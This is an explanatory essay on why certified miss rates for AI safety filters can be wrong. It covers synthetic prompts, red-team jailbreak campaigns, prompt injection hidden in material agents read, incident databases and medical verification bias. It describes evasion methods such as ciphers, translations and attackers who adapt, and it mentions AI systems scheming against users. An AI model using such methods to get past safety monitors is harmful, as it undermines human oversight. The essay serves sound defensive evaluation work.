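Research outside safety suggests that generated tests are often too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new questions often followed the original guidelines but were easier for language models than the human-written ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that synthetic tests often overrate search systems built on language models, and that GPT-4, used as a judge, is biased toward systems and queries that resemble its own output. This bias is another reason for concern when a generator and a classifier are related.

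Designers can also make synthetic prompts harder on purpose. *NodeSyn* (2026) uses a structured method to generate nuanced questions about sensitive topics. Safety classifiers flagged language models' responses to its self-harm questions more often than their responses to human-written or ordinary synthetic ones. This measures how often models answer badly rather than how often classifiers miss the questions, but it suggests that a generator can produce difficult material if its designer asks for more than a plain list of harmful requests.

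### Anchoring prompts in real wording

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses style anchoring to try to make its training prompts realistic. For each new prompt, the pipeline retrieves an existing one on a similar topic and tells the generator to copy its length, tone and vocabulary. The generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in the same style, so that style can't reveal the label. Because language models tend to write more than requested, the pipeline asks for prompts shorter than the target length. A further step rewrites some of the prompts to sound more human.

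The reasoning is plausible, but the main benchmark results don't measure the effect of anchoring. They compare the classifier with others that differ in size, training data and definition of harm. To isolate the effect, we would need to train two classifiers on the same topics, one with anchored prompts and one with plain prompts, and test both on real harmful requests. For a certificate, it would be enough to compare one classifier's scores on anchored, plain and real prompts.

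The anchors also include fewer real prompts than their name suggests. The largest source, WildGuard's dataset, supplies about 31% and is mostly synthetic. ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations, together supply under 7%. Copying a real prompt's style doesn't guarantee realistic content either, since the content still comes from the generator.

### What the first Constitutional Classifiers study measured

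Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers designed to block information about chemical weapons, using real traffic to measure unnecessary refusals and synthetic attacks to measure misses. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. To create the attacks, the researchers combined known jailbreak techniques, new ones from internal testing and automatic changes to the text, such as ciphers and translations. They set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The model blocked 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them.

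The held-out techniques make this a better test than a random split of the training data, but the result doesn't establish a 5% miss rate on real attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the final answer contained enough harmful detail. Some attacks could have got past the classifiers and failed only because the model refused or answered poorly, so the classifiers' own miss rate could be above 5%. The researchers also chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms below set limits, which could make the result somewhat optimistic.

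All the attacks targeted the same ten questions, an average of 568 per question. If outcomes for the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 190. A miss rate computed from these attacks would also apply only to the researchers' mix of techniques. The 5,000 conversations can't provide a more general miss rate, because they may contain no genuine requests for help with chemical weapons.

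### Checks a developer can run

A developer can have a second, unrelated model rewrite the calibration prompts and see whether the classifier's miss rate rises. Running other classifiers on the same rewrites helps to explain a rise. If they all miss more, the rewrites are probably harder or less harmful, but if only one does, it was probably reacting to the first generator's style. Waibl and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret Ministral's drop. However, the two generators may share training data and phrasing, so a stable miss rate doesn't rule out that the classifier is reacting to a style common to both. Rewriting also can't add kinds of harm that the original prompts left out.

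A **real-versus-synthetic discriminator** is a model trained or prompted to tell generated text from real text. If it's right in a fraction a of cases on an even mix, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 95% implies a distance of at least 0.9, but the safety classifier's scores for the two kinds could still match. An accuracy of 50% gives only a lower bound of zero, and a better discriminator might still tell the two kinds apart. Waibl and colleagues tried four commercial AI-text detectors on five prompts of each type, and none scored the rewritten prompts meaningfully differently from the human-written ones. The synthetic prompts were still easier for most classifiers to catch than the hand-written ones.

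A discriminator also has to compare real harmful text with synthetic harmful text. *Fence* (2026), a paper on specialized safety classifiers, uses a prompt that defines real samples as safe and synthetic samples as harmful. A developer who reused this prompt would learn whether a model can recognize harm, not whether the generated attacks look real.

The most relevant check compares the lower tails of the scores by running the classifier on some real harmful inputs and counting how many score below the threshold set on synthetic examples. It needs no theory about style, but small samples make it weak. With 50 real inputs and a true miss rate of 5%, six or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so six misses would be a reasonable warning sign. But if the true miss rate were 10%, the check would still reach six misses only 38% of the time. The real inputs must also be representative,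 which a few obvious cases from an incident file would not be. If they are representative, the developer can also use them in the calibration itself.

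## Do red-teamed examples make the certified rate too high or too low?

Red-teamed examples should make the certified miss rate too high if the attacks defeated the same filter that the developer is calibrating and resemble its real misses. Red-team campaigns often don't meet these conditions. When they do, the calibration set should consist of the filter's hardest cases, because red-teamers usually keep the attacks that succeed. A threshold that catches 95% of those attacks should then catch more than 95% of ordinary harmful requests, and the mismatch should cause only extra false alarms.

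### How selecting for success can lower the miss rate

Suppose a filter misses 20% of real harmful inputs. The developer recalibrates it to a 5% target miss rate, using only a random sample of those misses. The threshold drops until only about 5% of the former misses score below it. The filter still catches everything it caught before, because those inputs score above the old, higher threshold. Its true miss rate is therefore about 5% of 20%, or 1%.

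If the filter originally misses a share β of harmful inputs, the new miss rate averages at most αβ. Adding ordinary examples weakens this effect. If half the calibration set is randomly sampled from misses and half from all real harmful inputs, the true rate is about 1.7%.

The lower threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for harmful inputs and −1 for harmless ones. The original threshold flags 1.5% of harmless inputs. A threshold that actually misses 5% of harmful inputs would flag 8.8% of harmless ones, while the threshold set using the selected misses flags 25%.

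A second check can avoid much of this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its first study of these classifiers, describes a two-stage filter. The researchers set the threshold of the first stage, which uses little compute, so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. That stage also flagged about 10% of traffic. This rate would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal, but a flag only sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier.

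The 1% result also depends on having a random sample of the real misses, and testers' attacks aren't one. Recalibrating an unchanged filter on only its own misses can't raise its miss rate, because every calibration score lies below the old threshold. But the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Testers who stop revising a prompt once it gets past the filter may produce successes that score just below the threshold. In the normal example, the old threshold is 1.16. If the testers' successes are spread evenly between 1.00 and 1.16, calibrating on them to a 5% target gives a threshold of 1.01, and the filter still misses 16% of real harmful inputs.

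### Are red-team prompts harder in practice?

OpenAI has published several comparisons between red-team prompts and other harmful or borderline prompts. Most test how safely a language model answers without a filter, so they provide only indirect evidence about a filter's scores.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get information the model should withhold, and its answers to their prompts were safe 87.9% of the time. A second set of prompts resembled production traffic, which OpenAI had filtered to keep mainly weapons-related and dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). The model's answers to these were safe 96.9% of the time. The red-team prompts produced unsafe answers about four times as often as the second set, compared with a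 little over twice as often for o4-mini, an earlier model.

Two later cards allow similar comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and a mixed set of biology prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming and production. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the monitoring system as well as for the model. The system flagged 94.8% of harmful biology examples in a set that combined difficult production cases, conversations from investigators and synthetic examples. OpenAI also reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers who attempted six tasks related to novel biological threats.

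| System tested on biology prompts | Failure rate on red-teamed examples | Failure rate on the comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no filter | 22.1% | 9.5% (filtered production-like prompts) |
| ChatGPT agent's model, no filter | 12.1% | 3.1% (the same prompts) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no filter | 89.7% (attacks written for earlier models) | 5.7% (mixed set, severe cases) |
| GPT-6 Astra, no filter | 1.8% (the same attacks) | 0.2% (the same mixed set) |
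| GPT-5.6 safeguards | 6.5% | 5.2% (production, investigators' and synthetic examples) |

The red-teamed examples were harder in every row, as the conservative argument predicts. But the difference ranges from about 1 percentage point to 84, so a developer couldn't know in advance how much protection using red-team examples would add. The comparison sets are also far from random samples of harmful traffic, and the mixed set itself contains some red-team prompts. The pattern doesn't always hold, either, since the selected Gemini probe caught known jailbreaks more easily than the plain requests they disguised.

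In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that error rates on its hard test sets don't represent average traffic, because it built those sets around cases its models had handled badly. For a more representative figure, it took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

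That rate is calculated over all conversations, so it isn't a failure rate on harmful requests. If one message in 1,000 invited harassment and all the violations came in reply to those messages, the model would fail on 8.6% of them.

Failure rates can also differ widely between testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The remaining 17.1% is far above the model's failure rates on OpenAI's own mixed set, which were 0.2% for severe requests and 3.0% for dual-use ones. SecureBio counted refusals and OpenAI counted safe answers, so a harmless partial answer could count as a failure for SecureBio but not for OpenAI. A developer who calibrated a filter on SecureBio's requests would therefore be certifying it against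 a different definition of harm from OpenAI's.

### Attacks that defeated an earlier version

A prompt that defeated one system may be easy for its successor. On attacks written for earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. To test whether Astra had merely learned to recognize its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. These held-out prompts were still somewhat harder for Astra than the mixed set, but most of the difference had disappeared.

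Hard cases may not carry over between systems of the same generation either. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads through business services such as Gmail or Salesforce. They started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept 215, all of which had at least partly succeeded against the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the main test, 79.5% of these scenarios succeeded against Haiku, but only 32.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 81% succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used to select them. Calibrating on attacks that beat one system could therefore be strict for a second system but not for a third.

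The ChatGPT agent card describes a filter in which a first classifier detects biology content and passes it to a reasoning model, which judges whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI tested this reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples labelled by biology experts. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful examples.

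The 16.2% miss rate probably overstates how often the monitor misses real dangerous content, but selecting jailbreaks it had missed before doesn't guarantee this. An unchanged monitor at the same threshold would have missed all of those jailbreaks again. So either they made up no more than about 16% of the harmful examples, or the new version caught some of them. If it caught some, they were no longer a sample of the monitor's own misses, and the argument behind the 20%-to-1% example doesn't apply.

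OpenAI chose the threshold for the first classifier differently. It required the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content in data representing production traffic, and the classifier caught 96.0%. This method is close to the calibration rule, and it is practical because biology questions are common, unlike dangerous ones.

A set of attacks can become obsolete within days. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening when OpenAI had switched off the surrounding biology classifiers. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and an updated variant then refused every request in the test. Requests that had nearly always succeeded against the early variant would be useless as examples of the updated variant's misses. With full production safeguards on, every variant had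 refused these requests throughout.

### Attacks that the developer has already fixed

Developers run red-team campaigns mainly to find weaknesses and repair them, which conflicts with using the same attacks for calibration. In OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, the strongest attack initially solved 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards running. OpenAI then added more protections, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The drop shows that the repair worked against this attack, but it is weak evidence of how often the repaired system would miss a different one.

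Training the filter on the attacks to repair it makes those attacks unfit for calibration. Holding some of them out of training isn't enough if they use the same methods as the attacks in the training set.

Suppose 20% of real harmful requests use a certain disguise, and the developer retrains the filter on examples of it. At its current threshold, the new filter misses 1% of the disguised requests and 8% of the others. The developer then calibrates to a 5% target on fresh examples of the disguise, raising the threshold until the filter misses 5% of them. The filter still misses at least 8% of the other requests, so its true miss rate is at least 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.4%.

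Fixing one weakness can also create others. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreak detectors that score a prompt partly by comparing it with stored reference examples. Changing those examples to improve detection of one family of attacks could worsen detection of other families. The calibration examples therefore need to cover kinds of attack that the latest fix didn't target.

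### Limited time and fixed questions

Testers may also miss attacks that a more determined person would find. In one of Anthropic's campaigns against its two-stage filter, testers working for rewards found no single attack that got answers to all eight target questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the campaign did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A calibration set drawn only from the campaign would have contained none of them.

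The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found general-purpose jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute had information that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' decisions.

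Such access supports the conservative argument, because testers with inside information should find harder attacks than most outsiders can. But it may not make up for a lack of time. A real attacker can spend months on one aim, while a tester may have a few weeks to cover many. A red-teaming campaign may also find no successful attacks. Four private organizations tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is good news about the safeguards, but those tests would have supplied no successful attacks for a certification set.

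Using a fixed list of questions limits the variety of a red-teamed set, even when testers find many attacks. Anthropic's first study used ten questions. Its newer campaigns used eight, all of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme example in a published collection, where every prompt in one attack family made the same underlying request. They built a replacement with 850 different requests to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the topic.

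### Attackers who adapt after release

Attackers can keep revising a blocked request until it gets through the filter. The final request's score then depends on the threshold, so the request isn't exchangeable with the calibration examples. Zhang and colleagues' proposal for sampling red-teamers allows for adaptation within a conversation, but the conversations would no longer be independent if attackers learned from one to the next.

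Even if the certificate held for each attempt, repeated attempts would make a miss more likely. With a true miss rate of 1% and independent attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through.

The actual miss rate rises when attackers share methods that work. Suppose 10% of harmful requests start using a method that the filter always misses, and the filter still misses 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

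Red-teamers adapt as well, so their attacks may anticipate some of the change. Dingeto and Leeney tested how much adaptation helped a language model acting as the attacker in 96 scenarios. Allowing several attempts raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker revise its approach based on feedback added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so this second effect could be zero. Dingeto and Leeney also note that when an approach failed completely, the attacker mostly rephrased it instead of inventing a new kind of attack. People may adapt more creatively than the model did.

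Developers fix jailbreaks as they are found. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a team to fix those found through social media, a reward program for researchers and production traffic. The filter needs to be recalibrated after each fix that changes its scores.

### A filter facing new attackers

*AgentRedBench* also directly measures how a filter's miss rate changes with the attacker. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, to detect malicious instructions in the material that agents read. Two Anthropic models had written all the attacks in its training data. The researchers tested it on attacks involving four business services left out of training, and then on attacks written by other companies' models. The decision threshold was 0.5 throughout.

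| Test attacks | Number | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services left out of training | 133 | 0.8% | 0–2.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 14.5% | 10.4–18.6% |
| Written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 10.0% | 4.4–16.7% |

Dingeto and Leeney describe the change as a modest drop in detection. That is fair compared with other filters, since none of the four existing filters they tested caught more than 10% of the attacks in the first row. A certificate based on the first row would still be badly wrong for the new attackers, who got through at least ten times as often. The sets may also cover different services, so the new attackers' writing may not explain the whole increase in misses.

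The likely cause is the wording of the attacks. The researchers chose a small classifier because the attacks in their benchmark share surface patterns, which a small model can learn without much understanding of the text. Another company's model may use those patterns less often. When the researchers instead left one of three attack types out of training, the resulting classifiers missed between 11% and 18% of that type. Red-team examples from one attacker can therefore make the certified rate far too low, even when the developer tests the classifier on services absent from its training data.

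### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Anthropic's robustness test of its newer classifiers doesn't produce a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system, which judged prompts and answers separately, with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, which are mostly harmless. Testers then looked for attacks that would work across the eight target questions.

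The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They divided the number of such attacks by the number of queries testers had sent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
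| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The figure of 0.0089 per thousand divides the number of attack methods by the number of individual queries, including early drafts and failed attempts, so it shouldn't be read as a miss rate of about one in 100,000. Suppose the exchange classifier failed to flag 10,000 harmful requests among the 226,000 queries, but the answers weren't detailed enough or the method worked on only a few questions. The miss rate over all queries would be at least 4.4%, but the count of vulnerabilities would still be two.

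The figure also falls when testers are less efficient, because they send more queries for each vulnerability they find. Once someone has found a method that works, the classifier may miss close to 100% of the requests that use it, however many queries the search took.

The measure is still useful for comparing systems when the testers, questions and rewards are similar, because it reflects how much work an attacker has to do. The evidence here suggests an improvement but is not conclusive. Even if the exchange classifier and the older system had the same underlying rate, and vulnerabilities occurred independently, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Testers also needed more time to find attacks that answered all eight questions, with an average of 27 hours for each of the four on the older system and 100 hours for the only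 one on the exchange classifier.

Setting the threshold on harmless traffic controls refusals but not the miss rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found, as Biswas did, that detectors with thresholds set this way could miss most of a particular attack family even when they ranked attacks well overall. The false-alarm rate also depended on where the harmless prompts came from. One detector's threshold, set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, flagged 23.6% of those in a collection from real users.

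### Are attack success rates valid measurements?

Many red-team reports give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers often draw conclusions that comparisons of these rates don't support, because the rates measure different things or are poor measures of what they are meant to measure. The same objection applies to treating an attack success rate as a filter's miss rate.

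Attack success rates can be misleading when they are based on different numbers of attempts. In an outside test reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, hidden instructions had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each one would have a success rate of only about 0.6%. Comparing the 8.5% figure with another system's rate for single attempts would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

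The measured attack success rate also depends on how success is defined and which model judges it. With AgentRedGuard running, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 11.0% of scenarios if partial successes counted and 6.7% if they didn't. In a check on 178 attempts, a second language model judge disagreed with the first on 14 and found harm more often, which would have raised the overall rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

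An attack that the judge counts as successful may also produce an answer that is harmless in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two well-known benchmarks by hand and found that the labels didn't reliably indicate whether an answer would help someone do harm. Some attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that Cunningham and colleagues examined, and to 49% under another.

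Dingeto and Leeney accept that their success rates are higher than a random sample of scenarios would give, and they base their argument on how the models rank. But the selection may distort the ranking too, because they kept only scenarios that had already worked against Haiku. This probably makes Haiku look worse relative to the other models than it would on the full pool of candidates.

For calibration, the most useful record of a red-teaming campaign would contain every harmful attempt, including those the filter blocked, and the score the filter's current version gives each one. A developer can use this record to compute the filter's miss rate on the testers' attempts. A list of successful attacks contains only misses, so a developer can't use it to work out what share of attempts the filter caught.

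## What do incident records and selected traffic leave out?

Many incident files contain mostly harmful inputs that the filter caught, unlike a list of successful attacks, which contains only misses. A harmful input usually enters an incident file because a filter flagged it, a user reported it or it caused visible harm. The file leaves out misses that nobody reported and whose harm went unnoticed. A miss rate certified from such a file can therefore be far too low, even if every input in it is real and harmful.

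### When the filter decides what to record

Suppose a filter's current threshold misses 20% of harmful inputs, and the operator records only the inputs that the filter flags. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, the operator applies the calibration rule to a large file of these records, using the same classifier. Every recorded score is at or above the current threshold, so the rule moves the threshold up until 5% of the records fall below it. The filter now misses everything it missed before, plus 5% of the 80% that it used to catch:

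0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 24%.

Recalibrating has made the filter worse, even though it is certified for a 5% miss rate. A 1% target would give a true miss rate of 20.8%, and the file is too small to certify any target that would bring the true rate below 20%. If the operator keeps recalibrating with fresh records, the true miss rate rises to 27.8% after the second round and 52% by the tenth, while the filter is certified for 5% each time.

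A different classifier may do better on the same records. If the old filter caught 80% of harmful inputs and the new classifier misses 5% of those, these misses add four percentage points to the new classifier's overall miss rate. It also misses some share of the 20% that the old filter missed, so its true miss rate is between 4% and 24%. The rate is 5% if the two classifiers' misses are unrelated, but classifiers trained on similar data probably share many misses.

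*PinSieve* (2026) describes a production content-quality system that collects labels in this lopsided way. Items the system escalates usually get a label, while most of those it passes get one only through an audit. To estimate the miss rate, the paper therefore weights the audited items according to their chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which concerns the European Union's law on online platforms, explains that a random sample of flagged posts shows how often a flag is correct, but isn't enough to estimate the miss rate. That also depends on how many violations remain among the posts left online, perhaps one in 1,000.

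*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured the miss rate directly on a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky. The sample included 27 harmful posts, and the moderation service had labelled only six of them, a miss rate of 78%. With so few harmful posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 91%. All six labels came from automated tools, which is consistent with human moderators usually reviewing only posts reported by users or flagged by software. Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. The study's annotators judged replies without seeing the rest of the thread, which led them to dispute some of Bluesky's existing labels.

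### What user reports add

User reports can add some of the missed inputs to the file. Suppose the operator records every flagged input, and users report a share of the misses, regardless of the classifier's scores. The table shows the result of calibrating to 5% on the combined file.

| Share of old misses that users report | Old misses as a share of the file | True miss rate after calibration |
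|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Unless users report at least 21% of the misses, calibration still raises the threshold. The flagged inputs outnumber the reports and swamp them.

An operator can avoid this by recording how each example entered the file and calibrating only on user reports. If the filter only logs its flags, users encounter both flagged and unflagged inputs. The reports are then a fair sample as long as reporting doesn't depend on the score, and the true miss rate would average at most 5% even if users reported only one harmful input in ten. If the filter blocks what it flags, users can report only its misses, so the threshold would tend to be too strict, as it is with a random sample of successful attacks.

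Reports of real incidents depend on what users notice and are willing to share. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on the social network X for cases of AI systems scheming against their users. The paper warns that its collection favors behavior dramatic enough to post about, and users with the technical knowledge to recognize it. Confidentiality rules may also prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. The paper says the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can estimate how much higher without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

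Reports tend to favor easy cases, and they are of little use when the user wants the harmful output, because someone who obtains instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain. Reports work better for harassment or prompt injection, where the person who sees the harm is often its victim.

### What incident databases say about themselves

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on press coverage, and their maintainers acknowledge that this leaves some incidents out. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the collection represents "public incidents" rather than all known ones, because an event had to be notorious enough to attract press or research coverage. For much of the initial collection, a research assistant searched Google and opened promising links from the first three pages of results.

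The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise acknowledges that its news-based monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents worldwide. A small language model first discards news events that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger model checks the rest. This selection process has the same weakness as a filter's log, because the larger model never checks anything that the small one wrongly discards.

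The mix of harms in these databases reflects what outsiders can see. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's reports by the AI system's purpose, and the most common is making deepfake videos. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the founder of the AI Incident Database, finds that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English.

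This bias can build up over four steps. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and make it public, and then an editor has to record it. If obvious cases are twice as likely as subtle ones to pass each step, they are 16 times as likely to end up in the database.

Some harms have almost no chance of being recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents from three public databases and notes that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a distinct event to report. One product can also account for many of the recorded incidents, which reduces the effective sample size.

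Database entries are also hard to turn into calibration examples. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations in total. Six entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were broader accounts that presumably supply nearly all of the total. It would make no sense to treat the 12 entries as equal examples, and a news report seldom includes the full text that a filter would have to score.

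Press coverage can favor cases that are hard to catch. An incident that caused public harm got past whatever safeguards were in place, and journalists tend to prefer new kinds of failure to familiar ones. A public database may therefore contain more of a filter's misses than the operator's own log does, so evaluators have to check for each filter whether the records overstate or understate its miss rate.

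Companies could keep much better records, but they have a legal reason not to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, explains that a company's written account of harm can become evidence against it in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. Unfiltered complaints could be more useful for calibration than a short file of confirmed incidents because nobody has removed the doubtful cases, though someone would still have to label them.

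### Verification bias and spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that leaving out the unconfirmed patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Correcting the estimates requires assumptions about how doctors chose whom to check.

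Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them and normal in 400. Of the patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of those with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan missed five of 55 cases, or 9%. But if patients without biopsies have disease at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan missed 50 of 117 cases, or 43%.

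The corrected figure depends heavily on the five cases with normal scans. If the biopsies had found only two such cases, the corrected miss rate would be 23%, and if they had found one, it would be 13%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected miss rate of zero because it found no cancers among the women who tested negative and had a follow-up examination. Finding one would have raised the rate to 30%.

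A large American trial found many missed cancers by also checking men who tested negative. Doctors normally recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in a man's blood is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. The trial recommended one to every man still free of a cancer diagnosis after seven years. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues analysed the results in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* and found that a threshold of 4.1 ng/ml missed 79.5% of the cancers detected. This figure overstates the miss rate in ordinary screening, because the trial admitted only men with an initial PSA of 3.0 ng/ml or less, which excluded many cancers that the test would have caught easily. About four in five of the graded cancers were lower grade, and the test was better at detecting the more aggressive ones.

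**Spectrum bias** arises when the patients in a study are less varied than the patients doctors will test. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that this had contributed to early optimism, and later disappointment, about a blood test for bowel cancer and another for bacterial infection. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* describes a current example in studies of tuberculosis tests, which often enroll people who come to a clinic with symptoms. These people tend to have more bacteria, which makes the disease easier to detect, so the tests may miss many more cases when health workers screen a whole community.

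### How much do these biases inflate measured accuracy?

Two large reviews, from 1999 and 2006, estimated how study design affects the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A higher ratio means a more accurate test.

| Design feature | Review | Odds ratio relative to studies without the feature | 95% confidence interval |
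|---|---|---|---|
| Patients compared with a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 |
| Different methods used to confirm positive and negative results | 1999 | 2.2 | 1.5–3.3 |
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 2006 | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
| Patients selected because of a referral for the test | 2006 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |

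The 1999 review covered 184 studies and the 2006 review covered 487. The largest figure, 4.9, is the least certain, because only five studies used that design and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The last row shows that selection can also make a test look worse than it is. If a threefold inflation of the odds ratio came entirely from fewer missed cases, an apparent miss rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%.

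Neither review found a consistent effect from leaving some patients' diagnoses unconfirmed, but the odds ratio can hide this bias. In the 500-patient example, it is 14 both before and after the correction, because the miss rate rises from 9% to 43% while the false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) considered the two kinds of error separately and found consistent evidence of verification bias. Most of the biases it examined affected a test's ability to detect disease more than its ability to clear healthy people. However, a separate analysis of 705 studies found that the effects of most design features varied greatly between tests and were hard to predict.

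The same calculations apply to safety filters, with a flag in place of a positive test and a blatant request in place of a severe case. The medical figures don't apply, partly because attackers, unlike diseases, adapt to the test. If half of the attackers a filter used to catch switch to a method it always misses, its log will contain the same kinds of input but half as many, which could easily look like a fall in attacks.

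Doctors can also follow up patients who tested negative, since a missed cancer often causes symptoms later. A missed request for weapons instructions may have no consequence that anyone traces back to it. Operators can check more of the inputs the filter passed, though, because reading a stored conversation is much less invasive than a biopsy.

### Real conversations chosen for difficulty

An operator may also select real conversations because a model handled them badly. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from challenging examples in production data and says they don't represent average traffic. It introduced them because its models were scoring so well on older tests that further progress had become hard to measure.

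Difficult conversations give a cautious threshold only if the model and the filter do badly on the same requests. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are blunt and 20% are disguised, and a filter misses 2% of the blunt ones and 30% of the disguised ones, or 7.6% overall. If the model answers badly to 1% of the blunt requests and 10% of the disguised ones, disguised requests make up 71% of its failures. The filter then misses 22% of the requests in a test set built from those failures.

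Now suppose the model has the opposite weakness. It might write graphic violence too readily when a user openly asks for it in a story, but rarely when the request is disguised. If it answers badly to 10% of the blunt requests and 1% of the disguised ones, the filter misses only 2.7% of the requests in the resulting test set. Both test sets consist of real requests that the model handled badly, but the first overstates the filter's miss rate by a factor of about three, and the second understates it by almost as much.

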